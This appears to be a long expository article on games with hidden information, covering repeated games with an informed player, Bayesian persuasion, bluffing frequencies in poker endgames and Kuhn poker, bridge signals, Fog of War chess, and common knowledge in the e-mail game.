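Castellon Koltun and colleagues extend part of the theorem to other goals that depend only on long-run behaviour, such as keeping the frequency of successes above a threshold. The informed player can still guarantee cav u(p), and needs to disclose information only once, at the start. Disclosing it later would gain nothing more, since the opponent could wait until the disclosures were over and play well from then on. But the opponent may no longer have a single strategy that holds every possible informed player to that amount. Blackwell's method uses the payoffs of individual rounds, which some of these goals do not have.

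Economists use the same geometry to study persuasion. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and the judge does so if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. An incriminating result raises the judge's belief to exactly 1/2, and it occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, knowing that only 30 percent are guilty. As in the repeated game, the best result is the value of the concave function at the prior. The prosecutor must commit to an investigation in advance and report its result truthfully, whereas Aumann and Maschler's informed player signals through early moves in the game.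 Kamenica and Gentzkow call the two problems mathematically analogous because those moves do not affect the long-run average payoff.

### Short games

Near the end of a game, the opponent has little time to exploit what a move reveals. In a single round of the matching game, the informed player should use the knowledge fully and earn 1/2. With two rounds, the player does best by tossing a coin in the first and using the knowledge in the second, which earns an average of (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8. Using the knowledge in both rounds would earn 1/2 and then 0, an average of only 1/4.

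Renault gives a formula for extending such calculations one round at a time. The informed player maximises the payoff from the current round plus the value of the remaining rounds at whatever belief the current move produces. For the matching game at p = 1/2, it gives these averages:

| Rounds | Best average | Average from concealing until the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0.500 |
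| 2 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 9/28 ≈ 0.321 | 0.313 |

With four rounds, the player does better by revealing a little information in the first. The player chooses Top with probability 4/7 in state A and 3/7 in state B. This gives an expected payoff of 2/7 in that round instead of 1/4, and moves the opponent's belief in state A from 1/2 to either 4/7 or 3/7. The shift does not reduce what the player can get later, because the best total over the last three rounds is 1 whether the belief is 3/7, 1/2 or 4/7. To get that total, the player has to keep disclosing information gradually.

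In every game of this kind, the informed player's best average payoff stays the same or falls as the number of rounds grows. Experimenters have tested how well people manage the trade-off, but the calculation assumes an opponent who draws every correct inference.

### When both sides have secrets

In most games with hidden state, each side knows something the other does not. Aumann and Maschler extended their model to this case by letting each player learn a different part of the state. Timing then matters too, because each player would like to see what the other reveals before deciding what to disclose.

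Sorin describes how Stearns turned this idea into a proof. Any strategy for one player can release only a limited amount of information, so the other player can reveal nothing until nearly all of it is out, and then decide how much to disclose in return. The same is true with the roles reversed. Both players want to disclose last, but there is no last round because the game never ends.

As a result, the long game may have no value, meaning no amount that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir found an example in 1971 with four equally likely states, in which each player knows one of two facts that together determine the payoffs. The most one player can guarantee is an average payoff of −1/4, but the lowest average the other can hold them to is 0.

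If both players know the number of rounds, the game has a value, and Mertens and Zamir proved that this value converges to a limit as the number grows. Neyman showed in 2012 that if the players have different information about the number of rounds, the value of a long game can be any number between the two guarantees, depending on what each player knows.

### When the secret or the position changes

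The state is fixed in this model, so once the opponent learns it, they know it for the rest of the game. If the state changes over time, old disclosures matter less and the informed player can reveal more. Renault studied a version of the matching game in which the state stays the same from one round to the next with probability α, and only the informed player sees it change. For α between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run value is α/(4α − 1).

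At α = 1/2, last round's state gives no information about the current one, so the player can act on the knowledge in every round and earns 1/2. At α = 2/3 the value is 2/5, and with a permanent state it is 1/4. The value is much harder to calculate between α = 2/3 and a permanent state, and in 2018 Renault was still asking what it is at α = 0.9. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) applies results about repeated persuasion to games with a changing state like this one.

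In games where players move through space, their positions can change while the secret stays the same. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an American football attack with 22 players. The attacking team has secretly chosen a run through the middle or a throw to a receiver. The defence knows how likely each is and sees all movements. In the computed equilibrium, the attackers move the same way for both plays during the first half-second, which leaves the defenders less time to respond once the movements differ.

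Ghimire and colleagues explain that the informed side should sometimes reveal something at several critical moments, depending on positions and payoffs, so splitting the opponent's belief once at the start is not always enough. At each moment, the informed side needs to randomise among at most as many actions as there are possible secrets, which is two in the football example. This let them solve the game in under 30 minutes on a laptop, although even a coarse division of the possible movements gives a game tree of about 10⁴⁴⁰ branches. The result requires movements to have predictable effects, because random disturbances would prevent the attackers from controlling exactly what the defence infers.

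*Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) describes an earlier game by Hexner with the same tension. One player tries to end up close to a secret target, while a pursuer tries to infer the target and keep the player away from it. The game's simple equations of motion and costs helped Hexner find an exact formula for the best signalling.

### What carries over to board games

Signalling does more harm to the informed player in board games than in Aumann and Maschler's model. In the model, the payoff is a long-run average that no finite number of poor moves can change, so the informed player can signal without lowering it. A chess game has a single result, and a player who loses a piece while misleading the opponent must play on without it. The position also never returns to what it was, so there is no fixed function u to consult. The value of hiding a piece depends on where the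 other pieces stand and may disappear within a move or two.

The model also assumes a prior that both players know. A poker deal provides one, but poker is closer to the short game with secrets on both sides, because both players hold secret cards and a hand lasts only a few rounds of betting. Stratego players place their own pieces, so the starting belief depends on the opponent's strategy, as it does in Fog of War chess. In both games, each new hidden move gives a player more to conceal.

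Hidden moves can also help the informed player. When the opponent sees every move, the player can conceal knowledge only by not using it. Aumann and Maschler showed that when the opponent receives only partial signals about the moves, the player can use knowledge without revealing it. The player can act differently in each state, as long as the signals that reach the opponent have the same probabilities in every state. The theorem still holds if u(p) stands for the most the player can earn without revealing anything, even while using the knowledge.

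The knight move to c3 in the Fog of War opening comes close to concealing what White knows. White uses the knowledge that Black's queen is on d5, but Black sees the same board as after nine other moves. Black learns nothing about White's knowledge if White plays one of these ten moves equally often with and without it. Black may still suspect the knight move because it is strong.

A player also has to know an opponent's belief to split it. Sorin and Zamir constructed a game in 1985 in which one player knows the state but not the probability the opponent assigns to it, and found that the long game has no value. Fog of War players are usually in this situation, since neither can see which squares the other can see.

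## Bluffing and other signals an opponent reads

A player who knows something the opponent does not can also choose moves to influence what the opponent believes. A *signal* is a move considered for its effect on another player's beliefs. As with the bets in the earlier three-card example, a move changes those beliefs only if the player makes it more often in some hidden states than in others.

### Kinds of signal

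A *bluff*, such as a bet with a Jack, is a move that works because the opponent must allow for a stronger hidden position than the real one. In slow play, the opposite, a player with a strong hand checks in the hope that a weaker hand will bet. Both occur in the known equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker, according to *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025).

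Bluffs and slow play make strong and weak hands harder to tell apart. A *costly signal* can make the difference visible. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the example of an employer who cannot tell before hiring whether a worker will produce 1 or 2. Education adds nothing to output, but y units of it cost the less productive worker y and the more productive one only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units and 1 to everyone else. Buying y\* units would leave the less productive worker with 2 − y\*, which is worse than 1 if y\* is above 1. It would leave the more productive worker with 2 − y\*/2, which is better than 1 if y\* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive worker buys education, so the employer can tell the two apart. If education cost both workers the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would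 learn nothing.

*Cheap talk* is a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study an informed sender whose interests partly match those of the receiver. In equilibrium the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, works through a case in which the truth is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount b.

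Suppose the sender wants an action 0.1 above the true number, so b is 0.1. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add 0.1 to each one. The sender can credibly say only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the receiver then chooses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Senders with lower numbers prefer 0.15 and those with higher numbers prefer 0.65, so none has a reason to lie. Once b reaches 0.25, the sender can't credibly say anything about the number.

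### Talk between opponents

Talk does not change the value of a two-player zero-sum game, in which the opponents have no shared interest. Let v be the sender's equilibrium value in the game without messages. The receiver can hold the sender to at most v by ignoring all messages and playing the equilibrium strategy of that game. The sender can secure at least v by choosing messages at random and playing their own equilibrium strategy from that game. Wolitzky notes that this result need not hold if the players merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders, without one player's gain exactly matching the other's loss.

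Talk can still help a player whose opponent believes it. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, describes a model by Vincent Crawford in which one player announces a move before a zero-sum game. The announcement matters only because some players always tell the truth or always lie about their plans, and some always believe what they hear or always believe the opposite.

An opponent can't dismiss a bet the way they can a message, because a bet changes what is at stake. They give up every pot if they always fold and pay off every strong hand if they always call. Apart from any signalling, a player with a strong hand has reason to bet because a call wins them more money. Players therefore bet more often with strong hands than with weak ones, so a bet carries information. A player could hide that information by betting with every hand or with none, but this usually loses money.

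### The simplest bluff

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a game in which Player 1 draws a card that is certain either to win or to lose. Only Player 1 sees the card, but both players know the probability w that it wins. With P dollars in the pot, Player 1 can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet B dollars, in which case Player 2 folds or calls.

Player 1 should bet with every winning card. To find how often to bluff with the losing ones, suppose that bluffs make up a share x of all bets. A call wins the pot and the bet, P + B, against a bluff, and loses B against a winning card. Folding wins and loses nothing further. Player 2 is indifferent between the two when

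x(P + B) − (1 − x)B = 0, so x = B/(P + 2B).

Now suppose that Player 2 calls with probability c. With a losing card, Player 1 gets nothing from checking. A bluff wins P if Player 2 folds and loses B if Player 2 calls, so Player 1 is indifferent when

(1 − c)P − cB = 0, so c = P/(P + B).

If each player has put in an ante of $1 and the bet is $2, then P = B = 2. One third of Player 1's bets should be bluffs, and Player 2 should call half the time. If the card wins one time in four, Player 1 has three losing cards for every winning one and needs one bluff for every two winning bets. Player 1 therefore bluffs with one losing card in six. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the same figure for this case. The table shows Player 1's average result, counting the ante.

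| Player 1, with a losing card | Player 2 always folds to a bet | Player 2 always calls |
|---|---|---|
| never bluffs | −$0.50 | $0.00 |
| bluffs 1 time in 6 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| always bluffs | +$1.00 | −$1.50 |

If Player 1 never bluffs, Player 2 can fold to every bet, and winning cards earn only the ante. If Player 1 always bluffs, Player 2 can call every time. Bluffing one time in six prevents Player 2 from exploiting Player 1's bets. Player 2 likewise avoids being exploited by calling half the time. If Player 2 called less often, Player 1 would profit from bluffing with every losing card. If Player 2 called more often, Player 1 would stop bluffing and collect more from the winning cards.

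With a losing card, Player 1 loses $1 by checking and an average of $1 by bluffing. Bluffing helps because it forces Player 2 to call some bets. With a winning card, Player 1 then wins $3 half the time and earns $2 on average instead of $1.

These frequencies apply only when w, the proportion of winning cards, is below (P + B)/(P + 2B), which is 2/3 in this example. At or above that threshold, Player 1 can bet with every card and Player 2 should always fold.

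### Larger bets and later rounds

A larger bet gives the caller worse odds, so a larger share of such bets can be bluffs. It also puts more of the bluffer's money at risk, so the opponent can call less often and still deter excessive bluffing.

| Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets Player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|
| half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| the pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

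Ferguson and Ferguson report Cutler's result that Player 1 does best to bet the maximum whenever they bet. If Player 1 varies the bet size with the card, Player 2 may be able to infer the card from the bet.

A second round of betting makes early bluffs more common. Suppose w is still 1/4, the first bet is $2 and the second is $6, each matching the pot at the time. Player 1 makes the first bet with 5/12 of the losing cards and bets again with 2/5 of those. Bluffs make up 5/9 of first bets but 1/3 of second bets. Player 2 folds to half of the first bets, even though most are bluffs, because a call may lead to a larger bet. The extra round raises Player 1's average result from a loss of 25 cents to a gain of 12.5 cents.

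### Kuhn's three-card poker

Only Player 1 has a secret in the endgame above, but in Kuhn's three-card game, from *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, both players have one and either may bluff. The earlier example used this game, with its $1 ante and $1 bet, but covered only the case where Player 1 bets. If Player 1 checks, Player 2 can also check, which leads to a showdown, or bet $1, after which Player 1 calls or folds.

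A player should never call with a Jack or fold a King. A player with a Queen gains nothing by betting, since an opponent with a Jack will fold and one with a King will call. Kuhn uses arguments like these to reduce the game to a few uncertain choices and then finds every equilibrium. The table gives the probability of each action, in the notation of *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which uses the game to test a poker program.

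| Action | With a Jack | With a Queen | With a King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bets at the start | α | 0 | 3α |
| Player 1 checks, then calls a bet | 0 | α + 1/3 | 1 |
| Player 2 bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

In equilibrium, Player 1 may choose any α from 0 to 1/3, but Player 2 has only one strategy. The pot is $2 and the bet is $1, so by the endgame formulas a quarter of the bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call two thirds of the bluffs. Each frequency in the table serves to produce one of these two proportions.

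Player 1 bets with a Jack one third as often as with a King, so a Player 2 who holds the Queen faces one bluff for every three strong bets. If Player 1 bluffed less often, Player 2 would fold every Queen and the King would win only the ante. If Player 1 bluffed more often, Player 2 would call with every Queen. After a check, Player 2 bets with a Jack one third of the time, which puts a Player 1 who holds the Queen in the same position.

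Player 2's calls with the Queen keep Player 1 from bluffing with every Jack. When Player 1 bluffs with a Jack, Player 2 holds a King half the time and always calls. The other half of the time, Player 2 holds a Queen and calls one time in three. Player 2 therefore calls the bluff with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. If Player 2 called with a Queen more often, Player 1 would stop bluffing.

Player 1 must also call often enough to deter Player 2's bluffs, but how often to call with a Queen depends on α. If Player 1 bets with most Kings at the start, few of the hands that check are Kings, so Player 1 must call with more Queens. At α = 1/3, Player 1 bets with every King and later calls with two Queens in three. At α = 0, Player 1 slow-plays every King and needs to call with only one Queen in three. For every α from 0 to 1/3, Player 1 calls two thirds of Player 2's bluffs.

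Player 1 can choose α freely because betting and slow-playing a King earn the same. A bet wins an extra dollar if Player 2 has the Queen and calls, which has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. A check wins an extra dollar if Player 2 has the Jack and bluffs, which also has probability 1/6.

The value is easiest to calculate at α = 0, where Player 1 always checks first.

| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | What follows Player 1's check | Player 1's average |
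|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Player 2 checks | −$1 |
| Jack | King | Player 2 bets, Player 1 folds | −$1 |
| Queen | Jack | Player 2 bets 1/3 of the time, Player 1 calls 1/3 of the bets | +$2/3 |
| Queen | King | Player 2 bets, Player 1 calls 1/3 of the time | −$4/3 |
| King | Jack | Player 2 bets 1/3 of the time, Player 1 calls | +$4/3 |
| King | Queen | Player 2 checks | +$1 |

The six results add up to −1/3. The deals are equally likely, so Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand, or about 5.6 cents. Kuhn attributes this disadvantage to having to act first.

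How much players bluff depends on the bet's size relative to the ante. Kuhn found that if the bet is smaller than the ante, both players bluff but Player 1 never slow-plays. If it is between one and two antes, only Player 2 bluffs. At twice the ante, nobody bluffs and the game is even. A bluff of that size loses money if the opponent calls more than half the time. Player 1 checks every King at this bet size, so a Player 2 who bluffs with the Jack faces a King half the time, and those calls alone remove the profit.

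Games with more hands have similar solutions. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) gives an equilibrium for decks of three or more cards and confirms it numerically for up to 500. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's poker model, the first player bets with high and low hands and checks with those in between, without randomizing. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that this equilibrium disappears if the player can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's solution for that case, the player bluffs at random with low hands.

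### Bluffing on a chessboard

A player can bluff whenever the opponent cannot see part of the position, even in a game without cards or talk. Zhang and Sandholm give an example from a game that Obscuro played against itself. White's bishop captures on d6, where White knows that Black can recapture. No white piece protects the bishop, but Black doesn't know where the white queen is. If the white queen were on d1, it would protect the bishop, and Black would lose the black queen by recapturing with it.

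A rough calculation shows how strong this bluff is. A bishop is usually valued at three pawns and a queen at nine, so recapturing wins 3 pawns if White is bluffing and loses 9 − 3 = 6 pawns if the white queen is on d1. Black should therefore recapture only if such captures are bluffs more than two thirds of the time. Obscuro can discover bluffs of this kind because its search allows for the opponent's uncertainty.

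A possible threat can be just as useful as a pretended defence. In the opening described earlier, with pawns on c4 and d5, White usually plays a knight to c3 but occasionally attacks the king with the queen from a4. Black sees the same board after either move, so Black needs one reply that works against both. Moving a pawn to c6 blocks the queen's diagonal and protects d5, but when White takes on d5, Black cannot recapture without risking the king or queen.

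The queen move can be rare because Black risks losing much more than a pawn. Suppose that losing the king is as bad as losing 20 pawns. Protecting only the d5 pawn saves Black one pawn when White has moved the knight, but loses the equivalent of 20 when White has moved the queen. These gains and losses balance if White moves the queen once in 21 games. In the other 20, the knight move benefits because Black still has to allow for the possibility that White has moved the queen.

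White has to play the queen move sometimes, and Black sometimes leaves the king open. In 10,000 games of Obscuro against itself, ten ended within six moves by each side, all because one player did not guard against a queen on this diagonal or the matching one on the other side. In the shortest game, Black pushed the d-pawn again while the queen stood on a4, and lost the king. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games are probably part of optimal play, since "bluffs must sometimes get called".

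The threat also affects earlier moves. Obscuro answers White's first move by moving a pawn to d5 in only 0.9 percent of games, and it often puts a pawn or knight on c6 to block the diagonal. White scored 57.5 percent in these games, compared with about 55 percent in ordinary chess, and Zhang and Sandholm believe the weak diagonal explains the difference.

Military feints follow the same principle. Sobel describes a model by Hendricks and McAfee in which an attacker knows which of two fronts matters more, and a defender sees only an unreliable signal of where the attacker is sending forces. The attacker wants to concentrate on the important front but also wants the defender to focus on the other. In equilibrium, the attacker randomizes where it sends its forces.

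### Signals to a partner

In contract bridge, where two partnerships compete to win tricks, a player may signal to a partner while the opponents watch. After the bidding, one player, the declarer, plays their own cards and those of their partner, the dummy, whose hand lies face up. The two defenders cannot see each other's hands and may not discuss them, so they signal with the small cards they play. Under one common convention, a defender plays high then low to show an even number of cards in the suit, and low then high to show an odd number. Partners must disclose their conventions, so the declarer can read the signal too.

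A defender's choice between two small cards usually has no direct effect on the score, which makes the signal cheap talk. It can still help the defenders, even though the two sides play a zero-sum game, because the declarer can ignore the signal but cannot stop the other defender from using it.

Suppose the dummy holds the King, Queen, Jack, 10 and 9 of a suit and has no high card in any other. One defender, East, has the Ace and two small cards. The declarer has two or three of the five cards in the suit that East can't see, and the other defender, West, has the rest. East wants to play the Ace when the declarer plays their last card in the suit, because the declarer then can't get back to the dummy's winners. The table shows how many tricks the declarer wins in the suit.

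| Declarer's cards in the suit | East takes the Ace in the second round | East takes it in the third |
|---|---|---|
| two | 1 | 2 |
| three | 4 | 2 |

If West shows an odd number, West has three cards and the declarer two, so East should take the second round. If West shows an even number, East should wait. An honest signal saves the defenders one or two tricks, and the declarer can do little with the information because the dummy's cards are already strong enough to win.

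Honest signals hurt the defenders more when the declarer has to guess. Suppose the declarer and dummy hold nine cards in a suit, including the Ace, King and Jack. The defenders have the Queen and three small cards. The declarer plays the Ace, and both defenders follow with small cards. The declarer then leads towards the King and Jack in the dummy, and West plays the last small card. The declarer must now choose between the King, which will capture the Queen if East has it, and the Jack, which will win if West has the Queen.

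West has shown two cards in the suit and East one, which leaves 11 unknown cards in West's original hand and 12 in East's. With no other evidence, the Queen is with East with probability 12/23, or 52 percent, so the declarer's guess is only slightly better than even. If West signals honestly, the declarer can locate the Queen, because an even number of cards in the suit means that West began with two small ones and East has the Queen, while an odd number means that West has it. East has no decision to make in this suit and gains nothing from the signal.

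A *false card*, one chosen to mislead, can help the defenders here. But if West always reversed the convention in such positions, the declarer could read the signals in reverse. West does better with non-revealing play, which means playing the two small cards in random order whatever the holding. In the earlier example, a false signal could make East take the Ace at the wrong time. False cards therefore help when the declarer needs the information and the partner either doesn't need it or can work it out from the bidding and their own cards. Defenders who use them too often make their partners trust honest signals less.

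### Whether a bluff deceives

A bluff can move an equilibrium opponent's belief away from the truth, even though that opponent knows how often the other player bluffs. In the endgame with a $2 pot and a $2 bet, Player 2 initially believes that Player 1 has a winning card with probability 1/4. A bet raises this to 2/3, which is correct on average because two thirds of bets come from winning cards. But when Player 1 is bluffing, the card is certain to lose, and Player 2 would have known this if Player 1 had checked. The bluff instead makes Player 2's belief less accurate than it was before the bet.

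Sobel counts this as deception. He defines a message as deceptive if the sender could have brought the receiver's belief closer to the truth with a different message. It is also a bluff if the sender would have acted differently had the receiver known the truth. A player who uses a mixed strategy in the equilibrium of a zero-sum game is usually bluffing, and slow play is also a bluff. Education in Spence's example is not a bluff, because the employer ends up with a correct belief. The worker would not have bought the education if the employer could have seen their productivity directly, and Sobel calls such behaviour a charade.

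Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whose view Sobel discusses, reserve the word "deception" for beliefs that are inconsistent with the prior odds and the sender's actual strategy, so deception in this sense cannot occur in equilibrium. The two definitions agree about what happens in the game. An equilibrium bluff can mislead Player 2 about a particular card, but not about how often Player 1 bluffs.

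The difference affects where the profit comes from. Against an equilibrium opponent, a bluff earns no more than a check with the same card, and bluffing is profitable only because strong hands get called more often. If Player 2 wrongly believes that Player 1 never bluffs, and so folds to every bet, each bluff wins the $2 pot and is profitable without those extra calls. Such a bluff is deceptive by either definition.

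## What the opponent knows, and what they know about us

A player who bluffs relies on knowing what the opponent does not know. In the bishop bluff described earlier, White captured on d6 knowing that Black could not see the white queen. Before recapturing, Black should consider whether White knows this, and White should consider whether Black will think of it. Each step adds an *order* of knowledge. A fact is *common knowledge* when these orders continue without end: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

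### Counting the orders

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) gives a small game in which the orders of knowledge are easy to count. Chance picks a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. Player 1 learns whether the number is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Player 2 learns whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Both then choose heads or tails simultaneously. If both choose heads, Player 1 wins the number from Player 2. If both choose tails, Player 1 wins 5 minus the number. Otherwise neither player wins anything.

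To find the orders of knowledge, draw a point for each history and link two points if some player cannot tell those histories apart. Here the links form a chain:

1 — 2 — 3 — 4 — 5

Player 2 cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Player 1 cannot tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. Suppose the number is 1, which Player 1 knows. For each of the other numbers, the table shows how far the players' knowledge extends.

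| Number | Links from 1 | What the players know |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Player 2 does not know that the number is not 2 |
| 3 | 2 | both know that it is not 3, but Player 2 does not know that Player 1 knows |
| 4 | 3 | both know that both know that it is not 4, but the next order fails |
| 5 | 4 | both know that both know that both know that it is not 5, but the next order fails |

Player 2's uncertainty causes the failure in the second row. If the number were 2, Player 1 would think that it might be 3. In general, if a history is k links from the true one, the statement "everyone knows that it is not the true one" holds when "everyone knows that" appears up to k − 1 times in a row, and fails when it appears k times. The players can have common knowledge that a history is wrong only if no chain of links leads to it. The *common-knowledge set* contains every history that a chain reaches.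 In this game it contains all five numbers, even when Player 1 knows which is correct.

Histories that both players have ruled out can still affect the best move. In equilibrium, if Player 1 knows that the number is 1, they choose heads at least 80 percent of the time. If Player 1 dropped 3, 4 and 5 from the calculation, the best frequency would seem to be 40 percent.

The difference comes from what Player 1 would do if the number were 2. Player 2 cannot tell 1 from 2, and heads and tails are equally good for Player 2 only if Player 1's frequencies of heads with those two numbers add up to 140 percent. If 1 and 2 were the only possible numbers, Player 1 would always choose heads with a 2, which leaves 40 percent for a 1. But Player 1 cannot tell 2 from 3, and always choosing heads with a 3 would let Player 2 choose tails and pay nothing. Player 1 therefore chooses heads only 40 to 60 percent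 of the time with a 2 or a 3, which leaves 80 to 100 percent for a 1. Dropping only 4 and 5 does no harm because it gives 100 percent for a 1, which is one of the equilibrium answers.

### Nine links after two moves

Chains can be much longer in Fog of War chess. Zhang and Sandholm compare two positions that can arise after two moves by each side. In one, White has moved knights to c3 and h3, and Black has moved pawns to d5 and g5. In the other, White has moved a knight to f3 and a pawn to h3, and Black has moved a pawn to e5 and the queen to h4. In both positions, White's knights attack the two black pieces that have moved, so White knows the whole position.

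A chain nevertheless connects the two positions, and a computer search found that the shortest has nine links. If the first position is the true one, "it is not the second" is still true after adding "everyone knows that" in front eight times, but false after nine. The table shows one way to start a chain from the first position.

| White's moves | Black's moves | Who cannot tell this from the row above |
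|---|---|---|
| knights to c3 and h3 | pawns to g5 and d5 | |
| pawn to a3, knight to h3 | pawns to g5 and d5 | Black, who sees the knight on h3 but not White's other move |
| pawn to a3, knight to h3 | pawns to g5 and a6 | White, who sees the pawn on g5 but not Black's other move |
| knight to f3, pawn to h3 | pawns to g5 and a6 | Black, who now sees no white pieces |

Three links are enough to move White's pieces to their squares in the second position. Rearranging Black's takes at least six more, because the knight on f3 lets White see the pawn on g5, so White could not think that square was empty. After two moves each, the longest of these shortest chains has ten links.

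### How large the sets become

Information sets in Fog of War chess often reach a million positions. To show how large they can get, Zhang and Sandholm imagine both sides advancing every pawn two squares, so that the pawns block one another, and then rearranging their other pieces behind them. Each side has 24 squares on its first three ranks, 12 light and 12 dark. It can place its two bishops in 12 × 12 ways and its king, queen, rooks and knights in 22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 / 4 ways, for a total of about 2 × 10⁹ arrangements, any of which the opponent may have to consider. Neither player can see the other's arrangement, so the common-knowledge set contains every pair of arrangements, about 4 × 10¹⁸.

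These are lower bounds on the largest possible sets, and they count positions. Counting histories would give far larger numbers, because players can reach the same position by different sequences of moves. Sets of this size almost never occur in real games, where both sides try to gain information. The average number of possible positions during Obscuro's play was 17,264. In Kriegspiel, where players see none of the opponent's pieces, information sets sometimes exceed 10¹³ positions.

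| Game | Information set | Common-knowledge set |
|---|---|---|
| Fog of War chess | often 10⁶, can exceed 10⁹ | can exceed 10¹⁸ |
| two-player Texas hold'em | at most 1,225 | at most about 1.6 million |

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and everyone sees all the bets and the cards on the table. The opponent may hold any two of the other 50 cards, which gives 1,225 possibilities. The common-knowledge set contains one history for each way of dealing both hands, at most 1,326 × 1,225. Bets don't enlarge this set because both players see them, and each new card on the table makes it smaller.

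The chains in poker are also short. Each player can imagine the other holding a different hand, so three links are enough to join any two deals. A program can list the whole set in advance, and shortcuts specific to poker reduce the work to roughly that of handling a single information set. In Fog of War chess, hidden moves keep adding histories, and what each player sees depends on where the other's pieces stand.

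### A case where every order matters

If playing Fog of War chess well required every order of knowledge (what the opponent knows, what they know about what we know, and so on), no one could do it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which no finite number of orders is enough.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. The correct letter is A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Each player earns 2 if both choose the correct letter and 0 if both choose the wrong one. If they choose different letters, the player who chose A earns 1 and the player who chose B loses 3.

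Only Player 1 learns the correct letter. If it is B, Player 1's computer automatically sends a message to Player 2's computer, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost, so an exchange lasts 100 messages on average. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent. Every message that arrives adds to what the players know about each other's knowledge.

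The players still never choose B:

- If the correct letter is A, Player 1 earns more by choosing A whatever Player 2 does.
- If Player 2 receives no message, the correct letter is A with probability 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.01), or about 99 percent, so Player 2 also chooses A.
- If Player 1 sends one message and gets no reply, either the message or the reply has gone missing. The message is slightly more likely, because there is a reply only if the message arrived. Player 2 therefore has probably received nothing and will choose A. Choosing B would earn Player 1 less than 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 3 = −1/2 on average, while choosing A cannot lose anything.
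- If Player 2 sends one reply and hears nothing more, the same argument applies, and it continues for any number of messages.

When the correct letter is B, both players therefore earn nothing, even after 100 messages. If it were common knowledge that B was correct, they could both choose it and earn 2.

The e-mail example assumes that the players want to match each other's choices, that a failed attempt lowers their payoff, and that both can follow the reasoning through any number of steps. Opponents in a zero-sum game have no reason to coordinate. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021) prove in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* that, with the same e-mail exchange, the equilibrium value of any zero-sum game approaches its value under common knowledge as the chance of losing a message falls to zero.

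They also give a bound for payoffs between −1 and 1. If each player, with probability at least 1 − ε, is at least 1 − ε certain of the true state, the game's value is within 20ε of its value under common knowledge. For ε = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.02.

This bound applies only to players who are almost certain of the state, which excludes a Fog of War player facing thousands of possible positions. In the five-number game, which is also zero-sum, a history two links away changed the best frequency of heads. Gensbittel and colleagues prove that no fixed number of orders is enough for near-optimal play in every zero-sum game. In their construction, the players have to report long sequences of private signals, and the payoffs penalise the first player whose report does not fit the sequence. They prove a loss of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but strongly suspect that the true figure is much larger.

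### How many orders players use

Evidence from games suggests that high orders of knowledge often matter little. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and Sandholm took deliberately weakened strategies for ten small and medium-sized games and refined them during play, considering only nearby histories. Exploitability fell in nine of the games, including Kuhn's three-card poker, where it went from 0.0124 to 0.0015. It rose only in a 100-number version of the heads-or-tails game, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. Obscuro also drops distant histories and still plays at a superhuman level. A program can therefore improve without the higher orders, though these results don't measure how much better it would play with them.

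People also seem to reason only a few steps ahead about each other. In *level-k* models, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, and a player at each higher level chooses the best reply to the level below. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus. Level 0 requests 20, level 1 requests 19 and level 2 requests 18. A mixture of levels 0 to 3 and random choices best explained what people did in this game and two variants.

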